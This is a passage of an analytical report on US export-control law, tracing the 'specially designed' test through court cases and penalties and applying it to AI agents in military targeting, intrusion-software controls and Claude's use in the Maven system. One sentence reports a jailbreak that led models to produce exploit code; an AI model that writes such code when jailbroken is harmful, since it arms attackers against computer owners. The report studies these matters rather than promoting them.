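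The State Department chose 3,000 pounds because it judged that to be the minimum size at which such a vehicle could carry significant weapons, whether built-in torpedoes or a cargo of mines. It chose 24 hours because information used to direct a military or intelligence mission typically remains useful for that long. A vehicle moving at about three knots covers roughly 70 nautical miles in that time. The time limit also leaves out many civilian vehicles that people operate remotely, so it is in effect a legal threshold for autonomy.

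Companies and other commenters told State that the entry would cover vehicles in civilian use, including some models of Kongsberg's HUGIN, which people use in oceanography and in the oil and gas industry. State agreed that some of these vehicles had civilian uses but kept the entry unchanged in substance because it was concerned that a buyer could easily turn a large research vehicle into a weapon or a surveillance platform after the sale. Manufacturers could not use the releases for specially designed parts, even with extensive records of oceanographers' requirements, because the entry does not use the words "specially designed."

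State then wrote an exemption for the civilian work that its own entry had covered. The exemption applies to vehicles of up to 8,000 pounds in specified civilian uses. State intended it for tasks such as exploring for natural resources, inspecting infrastructure and studying the ocean. It lets a company take its vehicle abroad temporarily, and help foreigners operate or repair it, without a licence. The exemption does not apply if ownership, registration or control of the vehicle passes to a foreign person. A survey company can map a foreign seabed with its own vehicle, but it still needs a licence to sell the vehicle to the university that commissioned the map.

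The entry's advantage is that a manufacturer can check its vehicle against three numbers. But those numbers cover research vehicles as well as weapons, so State had to reintroduce purpose as a test through the exemption. It also had to decide how much control the American operator must keep. State could not put a figure on the wider cost because it had no useful estimate of how often people would export the newly listed items.

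Some physical features separate military from civilian products better than size does. The State Department's 2025 rule lists uncrewed, untethered underwater vessels that can scuttle or destroy themselves to prevent recovery, because State saw no compelling commercial purpose for that feature. Other features are less reliable. For example, an ammunition entry based on steel and tungsten cores covered common lead-free birdshot until the same rule excluded small shotgun pellets.

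State took a different approach to powered exoskeletons, listing developmental ones according to who funds them. The entry covers exoskeletons that the Defense Department funds under contracts dated after 20 January 2026. It excludes those that have entered production and those that the contract identifies as for both civil and military use. Two exoskeletons with the same strength and weight can therefore have different legal status because of the wording of a contract. This approach avoids accidentally covering a civilian manufacturer's machine, but it also misses an equally capable one that a company developed with its own money.

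The "specially designed" test usually depends on a part's connection to a listed item, its design history, and its equivalence to an ordinary part. Connection brings the part within the definition, and either of the other two can exclude it. An engineer can establish connection and equivalence by examining the products, but proof of design history must exist before the dispute begins.

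## What court cases and penalties show about unclear definitions

An exporter who misjudges an item's status can go to prison or pay many millions of dollars. American courts have therefore had to decide how clear an export rule must be before the government can punish someone for breaking it. The Constitution requires "fair notice", which means that a criminal law must be clear enough for ordinary people to understand what it forbids and must not let officials enforce it as they please. Judges apply this standard less strictly to business regulation because companies can consult lawyers and the regulator before they act.

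The present definition of "specially designed" took effect in October 2013. Three court cases, on a control panel, a riflescope and a microchip, and two penalties concern earlier events. Those penalties were against Boeing in 2006, over a chip in its airliners, and Pratt & Whitney Canada in 2012, over helicopter software. Penalties against Keysight in 2021 and against Boeing and RTX in 2024 involve exports after the definition took effect, so they show which problems remained under it.

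### One panel for two presses

In 1985 the American company Fiber Materials and its co-defendants agreed to supply the Indian government with a hot isostatic press, which applies equal pressure to a material from every direction. Such a press can make carbon composites dense enough for rocket parts. The Commerce list required a licence for presses with a chamber at least 5 inches across, and for controls "specially designed" for them. The first contract was for an 18-inch press, but in January 1987 the parties changed it to a 4.9-inch one, which needed no licence. On the same day the company's president signed a letter promising that the control panel and other subsystems could handle a larger chamber.

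The defendants shipped the small press and its panel in April 1988 without a licence. According to the prosecution's evidence, the panel had controllers for five heating zones, although the press had only two, and a switch could disable the other three. In 1991 the defendants' engineers connected the panel to a larger press from a Swiss manufacturer. The government argued that the panel was "specially designed" for a controlled press. The defendants replied that "specially designed" covered only equipment designed exclusively for a controlled press, and that this panel could run either press.

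A jury convicted the defendants in *United States v. Lachman*, but in 2003 the trial judge acquitted them because he found the term "specially designed" unconstitutionally vague. In 2004 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, reinstated the convictions. Dictionaries supported both a reading limited to exclusive use and a broader one, so the judges considered the purpose of the export statute. They reasoned that under the narrower reading, a company could escape control by giving a dangerous product one harmless function as well. They held that the term covers a device "intentionally created for use, and in fact capable of being used," with a controlled item, but not a device that would merely work with one in theory.

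The harder question was whether the defendants could have known this in 1988. Former Commerce officials swore that they had understood the term to mean exclusive use, and one said he had taught that meaning at industry seminars. The defendants also found minutes of a 1975 meeting of COCOM, which coordinated Western export controls during the Cold War. The American delegation had described specially designed equipment there as equipment "used solely for a particular purpose". In *US v. Walter Lachman*, a later ruling in the case, the First Circuit called these minutes perhaps the defendants' strongest evidence.

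None of this evidence helped the defendants show that the rule was too vague. The minutes were secret, and the judges did not think anyone could rely on informal remarks at a seminar. In their view, an agency denies fair notice if it publishes conflicting interpretations of a rule, or if it fails to explain a rule so obscure that only the agency can say what it means. They thought lawyers could work out what this rule meant from its purpose, and the company could have asked the Commerce Department for an opinion.

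The result is easy to accept here because the defendants had shrunk the press to just under the limit while planning for a bigger one. It would be harsher for an honest exporter who believed what a Commerce official said at a seminar. That exporter would have been wrong about the law and had to rely on good faith, which the trial judge had told the jury was a defence.

The 2013 definition answers the question in *Lachman*, but it might have helped the defendants. If its release for parts developed for both controlled and uncontrolled products had applied to the 1988 entry, the contract for the small press and the letter about a larger one could have served as the required documents. A court might have refused to treat the small press as a genuine use. If the court had accepted that use, the definition would have allowed much the same loophole that the First Circuit wanted to prevent, and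 the government would have had to rely on its end-use rules for missiles and nuclear weapons.

### Rulings that came late or stayed secret

Doli Pulungan tried in 2007 to export 100 Leupold riflescopes to Indonesia by way of Saudi Arabia. The US Munitions List covered "riflescopes manufactured to military specifications" but did not name any models. The State Department had told Leupold in 2003 that the list covered this model, but it had not told the public. At Pulungan's trial, an official testified that the department considered the scope military, but would not say which specifications it met or why. The judge then instructed the jury that the list covered the scope. In an earlier order, the Western District of Wisconsin (2008) had reasoned that the grounds for listing the scope were as irrelevant to Pulungan's guilt as the reasons for banning cocaine are to a drug dealer's.

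In *United States v. Pulungan* (2009), the federal appeals court in Chicago, the Seventh Circuit, used the same comparison against the government, noting that prosecutors in a cocaine case still have to prove that the substance is cocaine and not sugar. Congress had barred courts from reviewing designations made "in regulations", but no regulation contained the designation of this riflescope. Chief Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that the government's position would allow "secret law", under which an unnamed official could keep a designation in a desk drawer until prosecutors needed it for a criminal trial.

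Pulungan won on the narrower ground that the government had not proved he knew the scopes needed a licence. He had lied to business associates about the quantity and destination, and was willing to pay $1,000 for scopes that shops sold for $700. But his notes and emails showed that he was trying to evade an arms embargo on Indonesia that had ended in 2005, which did not prove he knew about the licence rule. He had never disputed that the scope was made to military specifications, and the judges said he would win even if it was, so the result did not depend on their criticism of secret law.

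Easterbrook also suggested that State add the riflescopes it had already tested to the regulation as examples, though he thought it futile to list every military riflescope because manufacturers keep changing their model names. The 2013 definition of "specially designed" does not solve the problem he was addressing, because the riflescope entry did not use that term and Pulungan could not have learned about the letter to Leupold from a better definition.

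The third case involved phase shifters, microchips that can bring two waves into or out of step. Zhen Zhou Wu and Yufeng Wei ran Chitron, which bought electronics in the United States for customers in China. They exported two models in June 2006. The Munitions List covered parts "specifically designed or modified" for certain military electronics, unless they were in normal commercial use. These chips apparently had some uses in civil aviation and mobile phones.

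Officials disagreed on how to classify the chips. Commerce classified them as dual-use items in February 2002. In August 2003 a Defense Department committee told the manufacturer orally that they belonged under the ITAR, but nobody published this advice. In December 2007, 18 months after the exports, State ruled that one model was on the Munitions List. It never formally ruled on the other model, but certified to the court before trial that the list covered it.

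In *United States v. Wu* (2013), the First Circuit rejected the argument that the Munitions List entry was too vague to enforce against these two defendants. Chitron sought military customers, Wu presented himself as an expert on export compliance, and suppliers had warned the company that both chips were on the list. The judges did not think the disagreement between departments made the law vague, since two police officers may also disagree about the length of a shotgun barrel without making a law about barrel length vague.

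But the trial judge had told the jury not to question the State Department's rulings, and the First Circuit held that this took away a question the jury had to decide. The government could not determine afterward that "some prior act by a criminal defendant violated the law". The court vacated the two phase-shifter counts against each defendant and upheld the rest, including counts based on the Commerce list. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts later announced that Wu's sentence had been reduced from 97 months to 84.

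The judges left open whether a ruling made before an export would bind a jury. They relied partly on the commodity jurisdiction procedure, through which Wu and Wei could have asked State for an answer. State's guidance suggested that they would have needed a letter of authorisation from the manufacturer, and the judges saw no reason to think they could not have obtained one. A reseller whose supplier refused to cooperate would be in a weaker position.

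The reform improved the wording of such entries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Specially Designed” Definition* (2012), which proposed the new definition, quoted the same Munitions List paragraph as an example of a broad catch-all that gave exporters no further detail. Under the current test, an exporter could look for an uncontrolled product in production that uses an equivalent chip. That is easier to check than "normal commercial use", but the State Department can still rule on an item after it has shipped.

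Departments can also disagree about how to classify an item. According to Export Law Blog, State treated certain microelectronic circuits as Munitions List items in a settlement with the electronics company Aeroflex, although both the company and BIS had classified them as EAR99. The current EAR definition makes such conflicts less likely, because a Commerce classification can release a part only if Defense and State have agreed to it.

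### Ordinary hardware with military software

Pratt & Whitney Canada delivered ten engines to China in 2001 and 2002 for the Z-10, an attack helicopter then in development. The company decided for itself that the engines needed no American licence, because they were identical to those it already supplied for a Chinese civilian helicopter. Their electronic control software came from Hamilton Sundstrand, an American company also owned by United Technologies. Hamilton Sundstrand had modified the software for the Z-10, believing the helicopter was civilian.

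According to the US Justice Department, modifying the software for a military helicopter made it a defense article, and the export charge concerned the software, not the engines. Hamilton Sundstrand stopped work in early 2004 after learning of a possible export problem. Pratt & Whitney Canada then made the modifications itself and kept exporting the software until June 2005. In June 2012, Pratt & Whitney Canada pleaded guilty to violating the Arms Export Control Act and making false statements. The three companies agreed to pay more than $75 million in a settlement with the Justice and State departments.

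Pratt & Whitney Canada knew from the start of the project in 2000 that China was developing an attack helicopter, so it could hardly claim to be confused about the customer. The old rules were unclear about how much a civilian program had to change before it became military. The word "modified" set no lower limit, so a new display format could count as much as a change in how the engine responded in combat.

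Under the narrower present test, the modified program could count as equivalent to the civilian one if the changes only connected it to the new helicopter, but not if they altered the engine's performance. Somebody would still have to decide which kind of change the programmers had made. Some releases also depend on what the developer knew. Hamilton Sundstrand thought it was writing for a civilian helicopter, while Pratt & Whitney Canada knew otherwise, so two similar versions of the program could have had different claims to those releases.

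Keysight makes test equipment for commercial, government and defence customers. Its Multi-Emitter Scenario Generation software let some of that equipment imitate many signal sources at once. Customers could use it to test radar against simulated electronic warfare, according to the law firm Barnes Richardson (2021). Keysight believed the software was subject only to light anti-terrorism controls under the EAR, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm. Between 2015 and 2018, it exported the software to more than 15 countries, including China and Russia. Some customers received full versions, and others downloaded trial versions from Keysight's website (Torres Law, 2022).

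In November 2017 the State Department told Keysight that the software might fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) and recommended that the company ask for a ruling. The department concluded that the software was controlled technical data, a term that then included software. According to Miller & Chevalier, Keysight agreed in August 2021 to pay $6.6 million to settle 24 alleged violations. It could spend $2.5 million of that on improving its compliance.

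All of this happened after the 2013 reform had made the definition clearer. Keysight, an experienced company, still put its product in the wrong regime for about two years before State raised the matter. It also lacked the protection that Pulungan had. The government must prove wilfulness to convict an exporter under the arms-export statute, but it can impose a civil penalty for an honest mistake.

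### A gyro chip in an airliner

The QRS-11 is a gyroscope on a chip. It is about an inch across and cost less than $2,000. It helped guide the Maverick missile. Thales also used it in a standby instrument that showed pilots of several Airbus, Boeing, Bombardier and Embraer airliner types how their aircraft was turning and tilting, according to FlightGlobal's *US State Department alleges violations concerning export of micro-electromechanical technology in airliners*.

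Between 2000 and 2003, Boeing exported 94 airliners containing the chip, including 19 to China, without State's permission. The Seattle Times' *Boeing pays $15 million fine* (2006) reports that State had ruled in 1993 that the chip had significant military utility. The chip's status was therefore fairly clear, but Boeing and State disagreed about whether the ITAR still applied once the chip was inside a civilian aircraft.

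State applied the see-through rule in full, considering both the instrument and the airliner military items because of the chip. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2006) noted that the chip made up only a tiny fraction of the aircraft's cost and that more than 80% of the chips reportedly went into commercial products. Boeing's lawyers advised that State had no jurisdiction over the aircraft, and the company kept exporting them after State told it to stop. Its executives argued that an enemy who wanted the chip had easier ways to get one than buying a $60 million jet and taking it apart.

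That argument has force as policy, but Boeing acted on it before anyone had accepted it. In draft charges, the State Department accused managers of declaring on shipping documents that no licence was required when they knew otherwise, according to press accounts quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2005). In March 2006 Boeing agreed to pay $15 million, out of a possible $43 million, and acknowledged the department's authority to decide what counts as a defence item. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Kid Gloves* (2006).

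By then the government had changed the rule to something close to Boeing's position. In January 2004 the State Department (2004) agreed to give up control of such sensors in civilian standby instruments, once it had confirmed in writing that a particular sensor qualified. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Licensing Jurisdiction for QRS11 Micromachined Angular Rate Sensors* (2004), Commerce took over one version of the chip that February. The transfer did not excuse earlier violations, which is why Boeing still paid two years later. After further changes in 2007, the same version could have any of these statuses:

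| Where the chip was | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Loose, with no civilian instrument planned for it | State |
| On its way to a factory, solely for use in a civilian standby instrument | Commerce, which in 2004 required a licence for every country except Canada |
| Inside a standby instrument, or an airliner with that instrument | Commerce, under anti-terrorism controls |
| Inside an airliner's primary instruments | State until November 2007, then Commerce |

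The chip itself was the same in every row. The second row also depends on purpose, because an inspector examining a chip could not tell whether it was bound for an instrument factory or a missile factory. Commerce further limited the concession by keeping foreign instruments and aircraft containing the chip under the EAR, however small the American share of their value, and State kept control of the technology for making the sensors.

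The rule also needed frequent revision. At first it covered only standby instruments, but manufacturers began to ask about using the chips in primary instruments and autopilots. State changed its list in June 2007, but Export Law Blog's *DDTC Still Can’t Find Its Way With Inertial Navigational Chips* pointed out that the change had no effect until Commerce changed its own list. Commerce did so five months later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expanded Licensing Jurisdiction for QRS11 Micromachined Angular Rate Sensors* (2007), which extended the rule to primary instruments and, for another version of the chip, to autopilots. Christopher Padilla, who later criticised the handling of the Fable directive as ad hoc, signed the 2007 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security revised the sensor controls again in 2016.

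The 2013 definition did not solve the QRS-11 problem, because it only determines whether a part is controlled, and the see-through rule still applies once a controlled part is built into a larger product. Equivalence might now release a chip with so many commercial uses from an entry for "specially designed" parts, but not from an entry that describes the chip by its performance. In that case, exporters would still need an exception for the particular assembly, as they did in 2004.

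### Who carries the risk of a mistake

When State revised its list of sensors and fire-control equipment in 2016, an exporter complained that the system left companies exposed. The rules allow a company to classify its own products, but Commerce had returned several licence applications without a decision because the government was unsure which regime applied. The applicants then had to ask State for a ruling, which the exporter thought went against the purpose of the reform.

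The Department of State rejected the complaint, replying that exporters had to determine jurisdiction but "must do so correctly", and that the government had a responsibility to question a classification that looked wrong. This is a fair statement of the law but a poor answer to the complaint, which was that uncertainty had consequences for the exporter but not for the government. State's best defence is that companies know their products and can ask for a ruling when in doubt. But a ruling helps only companies that realise they need one, and Keysight apparently did not until State contacted it.

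Large companies with specialist lawyers make such mistakes too. In 2024 Boeing agreed to pay $51 million over alleged violations, some of which concerned classification. Between 2018 and 2022 it had shipped flight-control parts for the Apache attack helicopter under Commerce Department licences when the parts needed State Department approval, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Boeing Settles US Export Control Probe With $51M Fine, Compliance Commitments* (2024). It had also misclassified exhaust parts, flat panel displays and aviation helmets. The State Department's *Proposed Charging Letter* charged Boeing with exporting defense articles, including technical data, without authorisation.

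The reform may have made the Apache error easier to commit. Moving many military aircraft parts to Commerce freed companies from the stricter regime but left parts of the same helicopter under two different sets of regulations. BIS had foreseen something like this in 2012, when it wrote that the difficulties of catch-all controls would largely move from one set of regulations to the other.

RTX, formed when United Technologies merged with Raytheon in 2020, agreed in August 2024 to a much larger penalty of $200 million for 750 alleged violations. State suspended half of it on condition that RTX spend the money on compliance. Many of the alleged violations followed from failures to establish which regime covered a product. Others were unrelated to definitions, such as employees carrying controlled data into countries under American arms restrictions. The case illustrates the effect of scale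 more than the ambiguity of any one term, since a large company that misclassifies a part once may repeat the error with every shipment.

The State Department has responded by making companies recheck their past classifications. Its settlement with Keysight required the company to verify the classification of all hardware and software in its ITAR-related business. The department had put the same condition in four settlements within three years, according to a law firm's analysis reported by Export Compliance Daily (2021).

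Checking old decisions is hardest where the answer depends on why someone designed a product. One of BIS's nine aims for the new definition was to let exporters, prosecutors and juries apply it without having to "divine the intentions of the original designer". Three years after the definition took effect, State made designers' intentions matter again for some sensors and related equipment. It had first proposed technical limits, but companies showed that civilian products met them too, so it controlled seven groups of items according to whether someone had "specially designed" them "for a military end user".

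Under this rule, a company whose product has military users must have documents from the time of development showing that it also had civilian users in mind, or no particular user. Without them, it must treat the product as military unless State rules otherwise. State accepted that the rule would cover some products originally developed for civilian or mixed use. It also accepted that later buyers might not know the designer's plans, and advised them to cooperate with manufacturers. State called the approach its "second best option" and promised to ask the public for technical criteria that could replace it.

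## Applying the export test to a general-purpose agent

Suppose an American contractor has built a targeting component for the US armed forces and now wants to sell it to an allied army. The component uses a general-purpose model, the same file that the law firm and the software company use, to summarise intelligence reports. A generic agent framework, or harness, runs the loop of tool calls. The contractor wrote a connector that turns the results into messages for the army's strike-planning system. To rank targets, the component uses a separate copy of the model, which the contractor fine-tuned on mission data such as old sensor reports and the target lists officers drew up from them.

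These four parts are military only because of their relation to something on the US Munitions List, so the contractor has to begin with the strike-planning system. The list in the eCFR's *The United States Munitions List* covers command-and-control systems that are specially designed to "integrate, incorporate, network, or employ" certain other listed articles. It also covers fire control systems, without the words "specially designed". If the strike-planning system fits either entry, the "specially designed" test gives roughly these results under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR):

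| Part | Within the definition? | Release that may apply | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged base model | Yes, as software for use with a listed system | Equivalence | Released |
| Generic agent framework | Yes, for the same reason | Equivalence or general purposes | Released |
| Connector | Yes | None, unless it is a civilian connector changed only to fit | Controlled |
| Fine-tuned copy | Yes | None, unless the contractor also planned civilian uses and kept the papers | Controlled |

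This is a reading of the regulations and not a ruling, which only the State Department could give.

### The model and the framework

The base model can rank targets because it can rank almost anything, including job applicants and hotel reviews. Such a general ability is not "peculiarly responsible" for a military function under the reasoning BIS applied to a garage-door opener. But the definition also covers any software "for use in or with a defense article", and that description fits the model once the contractor builds it into the component.

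Equivalence should then release it, because the law firm's assistant runs on an identical file. However, the ITAR text in the eCFR compares a program with one used in or with a "commodity", a term that excludes software. The contractor would therefore have to point to the ordinary computers that run the assistant, which are in production and not on the Munitions List. According to BIS, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) use "item" there instead, so under them the assistant itself could serve as the comparison.

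Timing can also matter. If a developer gave an army a new model months before any civilian customer had it, no civilian product using that model would be in production yet, so the developer would need documents from the time of development. A company that already had a defence contract when it trained the model might not qualify for the general-purpose release. It could still use the release for both civilian and military use, since a company with millions of subscribers should have plenty of documents showing that it planned civilian products.

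The framework qualifies in the same ways. The automatic release for screws and bolts has no counterpart for software, so even a small program that formats dates has to qualify through equivalence, design history or an official ruling.

Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* takes a stricter view. If AI identifies targets or guides weapons, the firm thinks officials are unlikely to consider "the AI layer" commercially separable from the weapon, and that the case for ITAR control grows stronger the more deeply the AI is embedded. This may be a good prediction of how officials would react, but it is a weaker reading of the rule. The firm says the test covers AI "specially designed, developed, configured, adapted, or modified" for a listed article. That wording closely resembles what the 2013 reform replaced, and none of the current releases depends on how deeply a part is embedded.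 The firm's view fits the connector and the fine-tuned copy better than it fits a file that law firms also use.

State could also control the base model under the eCFR's *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services*, which lets it designate an article that "provides the equivalent performance capabilities" of one on the list. If the off-the-shelf model ranked targets as well as a listed targeting program, the "specially designed" releases would not prevent such a designation. The designation would in effect control the model for its capability, and it would also apply to the law firm's copy because the file is the same everywhere. For that reason, State will probably use the power sparingly.

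### The connector and the fine-tuned copy

The contractor wrote the connector for one strike-planning system, knew this at the time and has no civilian product that uses it, so no release applies. The result is less certain if the contractor adapted a connector that an ambulance service uses to send a ranked list of emergency calls to a dispatch program. If the contractor changed only the message format, the case resembles that of the fuel pump that a manufacturer reshaped only to fit a military aircraft. Whether the function is also the same depends on how one describes it. Both connectors send a ranked list to another program, but only one sends targets to a strike planner.

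Fine-tuning may change the copy's weights without changing the software's design or algorithms, but equivalence also requires the same performance. Suppose the base model puts the right target first in 70 of 100 old cases and the fine-tuned copy does so in 85. The copy is not equivalent because it performs better. If fine-tuning had taught the model only to write its answers in the army's format, and it still scored 70, the contractor could argue that only fit had changed.

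The copy's design history is also military. Fine-tuning modifies an existing design, so the contractor's knowledge at the time of fine-tuning counts, and the original developer's civilian plans do not help. If the contractor had also planned to sell the same copy to disaster-relief agencies, and had documents to prove it, the release for both military and civilian use might apply. Classified mission data would be another obstacle, because classified information about listed articles is technical data in its own right under the ITAR.

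The ITAR reach most software by a second route. The Department of State counts software "directly related to defense articles" as technical data, and anyone exporting only software normally applies for a technical data licence. The releases explain what "specially designed" means, but the ITAR do not define "directly related". The outcome would probably be the same, since a model that serves every industry is hard to describe as directly related to one weapon system, whereas the connector clearly is. Even so, a contractor that argued only from the releases would not have addressed whether the software is "directly related".

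The likely split resembles the Pratt & Whitney Canada case, in which ordinary engines ran on software modified for an attack helicopter. The contractor can still sell everything together because the Munitions List has a paragraph for items "subject to the EAR used in or with defense articles". An exporter can include these items in its application to State if they appear in the purchase documents. A civilian model can therefore be exported inside a military system under State's licence without becoming a defense article.

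If the contractor sold the base model separately, it would have to check the Commerce Control List next. The 4E091 entry for model weights is gone, so whether the contractor needed a licence would depend mainly on the destination and the buyer, unless another entry described the model.

### Software, technology or data

The test also assumes that a model is software, which is uncertain. The EAR define software as a collection of "programs" or "microprograms", and weights are numbers that a program reads. BIS put weights under 4E091, where E stands for technology. The definition of "specially designed" does not extend to technology, and controls on technology usually depend on whether the information is "required" for a listed item.

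Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) considered both possibilities in a 2026 analysis, using the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on common export controls. The lists can cover software "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. They also cover technology required to achieve the item's controlled performance, characteristics or functions. Technical data can include "models" and "formulae", so Brockmann thinks the term could conceivably include algorithms, training data and trained models.

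Brockmann suggests looking for signs of purpose at each stage of building an AI system. Basic machine-learning algorithms have so many uses that they would rarely count as required for a weapon, even if the finished model did. Raw training data show little about a model's purpose, but the dataset reflects it more as people select, label and package the data. The contractor's dataset uses officers' target lists as the correct answers, which makes the purpose of the fine-tuned copy fairly clear.

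This could improve on the American test because an official can examine a dataset years later, even if the company has lost its design papers. Brockmann adds that many arms producers collect and label their own data or commission a proprietary dataset, which makes classification easier. The word "modified" in the Wassenaar wording would also cover the fine-tuned copy with less argument about performance.

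It helps much less with the base model. According to SIPRI's analysis, off-the-shelf models and datasets may end up in sensitive military systems, but controlling every transfer would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. Catch-all controls fill part of the gap, but under the international standards Brockmann describes, their military provisions apply to destinations under a United Nations arms embargo, so they would not normally cover an allied army.

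States also differ in how strictly they apply the same words. Developers almost always send models and data electronically, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. Investigators may therefore need audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. Some researchers may not realise that they are exporters.

Brockmann wants governments to publish guidance on when a model counts as "specially designed or modified", and to add entries for sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, with parameters for the related data and models. Governments could also name the end uses that should trigger control, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons. A model could then be controlled because of how someone builds it into a larger system. No agreed international rule currently identifies which military uses of AI call for especially strict treatment.

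### A new prompt, password or tool

The "specially designed" test does not refer to what a program is authorised to do. Suppose the allied army at first lets the component only suggest targets, and later lets it send orders directly to a drone battery. If the connector could carry both kinds of message from the start, the army only has to change a setting. All four parts would keep their classification, but the component would move up Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale because strikes would now follow automatically.

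A new prompt, password or tool does not change the model file, so an exporter cannot treat it as a change in the file's fit or performance. But the ITAR also define a "system" as a combination of parts, software and other elements that "operate together to perform a function". An assembled agent seems to meet that definition, and the three changes affect it differently.

A system prompt is the standing text that a developer places ahead of the user's requests. If a new prompt only specifies the agent's message format, it changes the agent's fit. If it gives guidance on weighing an air-defence radar against a fuel depot, and the agent's target rankings improve, it changes performance. A single prompt can change both. The text may also need its own licence, because technical data include "instructions" required to operate a defense article. A page of targeting guidance could therefore be a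 controlled item even if the model that uses it is not.

A password that lets the agent into the strike-planning system is harder to classify. The most natural reading is that it changes neither fit nor performance, even though it may be what allows the agent to act. Fit is a property of the software, which could already connect to the system, and the password does not make the agent better at ranking targets. Both export regimes have rules about passwords, but those rules are aimed at people who hand over a password that opens controlled data.

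Adding a tool most obviously changes the agent's function, which for software means the actions it performs. If an agent that could only read sensor reports can now steer a camera, it no longer has the same function as its civilian counterpart. The tool is also a separate program that the exporter has to classify. A manufacturer could reasonably describe the camera tool as just another feature, which leaves the product in production, while an official could reasonably call it a change in basic capability, which returns the product to development.

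The classification therefore depends largely on which item the exporter chooses to classify. If it classifies the file, almost nothing a customer does later will affect the result. If it classifies the assembled agent, an ordinary software update might require a new analysis, and a company that updates its agents every week would have to keep design records every week, under regulations written for products with fewer versions.

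### Controls on intrusion software

Export officials have faced a similar choice with hacking tools. After reports that governments were using commercial spyware against dissidents, the Wassenaar states agreed in December 2013 to control items connected with "intrusion software". The term covers software that evades a computer's monitoring or defeats its protections, and then takes or alters data or makes a program run outside instructions.

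The new entries listed systems, equipment and software specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, along with technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. They therefore covered a spyware company's control server but not the program the company planted on a victim's phone, so the victim could send a copy of that program to an analyst abroad without a licence.

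Security researchers objected that defenders use the same techniques as attackers. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks with software that delivers attacks. A researcher who shows a foreign manufacturer how to exploit a flaw in its product may be passing on technology for developing intrusion software. When BIS proposed in May 2015 to adopt the entries, with a licence requirement for every country except Canada, it received almost 300 comments. It did not go ahead, and the United States returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate.

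In December 2017 the member states narrowed the wording. They changed "operation" and "communication with" to "command and control", and exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also excluded software that only delivers updates, provided it operates with the authorisation of the receiving computer's owner or administrator and does not turn the updated program into a hacking tool.

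BIS adopted the revised entries in an interim rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. The rule added an exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets exporters send these items to most destinations without a licence but is narrower for government customers in some countries. Exporters cannot use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that somebody will use the item against a computer system without authorisation from the system's owner, operator or administrator.

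These rules show that an export control can refer to permission. An update service and a spyware installer both put new code on a remote computer, and the consent of that computer's owner helps to tell them apart. A rule on agents, however, would more often concern what an operator allows its own agent to do. The two kinds of permission can conflict, as when a company authorises its agent to enter a rival's network without the rival's consent.

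The entries could already cover some agents. A harness built to make a model write attacks and install them on other people's computers would probably count as software specially designed to generate or deliver intrusion software. A general-purpose coding agent might be able to do some of the same work, but it wasn't designed for that purpose. A model fine-tuned to write attacks is harder to classify, because "generation" seems to describe it even if it can't deliver anything. Commerce did not base its June 2026 directive against Fable and Mythos on these entries, although the jailbreak that prompted the directive had produced code for exploiting a flaw.

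### Claude in the Maven system

Anthropic's Claude has already served as part of a real targeting system, the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that a five-year contract announced in 2024 was to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands. The Pentagon used Claude through Maven to analyse intelligence data, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which drew on a BBC story.

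The Pentagon has since removed Claude from Maven. According to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Anthropic had insisted on contract terms restricting the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the department wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes". The department designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago", and about 90% of the whole transition was complete. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, reported that the full removal ran roughly two months late because Claude was in several systems.

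Accounts differ on how much Claude contributed. Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said replacing Claude had "no operational impact" and that people building applications choose their own models, which now come from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. Michael's account is a little different. He said military users found xAI's Grok much faster and OpenAI's newer models better than Claude. Sankar has a commercial reason to stress that models are interchangeable, because Palantir sells the ability to switch between them as part of its product.

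Sankar says that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. At 40 hours a week, that is a drop from 4,000 hours of work to four. If the figures are right, the swap suggests that no particular model was responsible for the gain, but it does not show that the surrounding software could achieve it without a capable model.

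Sankar denies that AI picks the targets. The question became more urgent after an American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, but did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in that strike. A supplier without that knowledge would struggle to apply any rule that depended on how its customer used the model.

Using Maven inside the American armed forces does not in itself require an export licence. The classification would matter if Palantir sold a copy to an ally or gave a foreign engineer access to controlled software. In either case, Maven as a whole might count as a listed command-and-control system. It might also fall under an entry for developmental electronic systems that the Defense Department funds, unless it was already in production or the contract described it as for both civil and military use.

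Claude's status would depend on which version Maven ran. If it was the commercial version, it should be released on grounds of equivalence, and the fact that Palantir replaced it easily supports treating it as an ordinary part. A version altered for the military would need its own analysis. Anthropic announced such versions, called Claude Gov, in 2025 and said they refused less often when given classified material. An official would have to decide whether fewer refusals made the model more effective at a designated function or only made it available for the work.

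The connectors and anything fine-tuned on mission data would probably remain controlled whichever model Palantir used. The limits Anthropic wanted would not change the commercial file's classification. It would be the same under a contract that banned autonomous weapons as under one that allowed every lawful use, even though Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over that difference.

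## Does the danger lie in the model or in what it is connected to?

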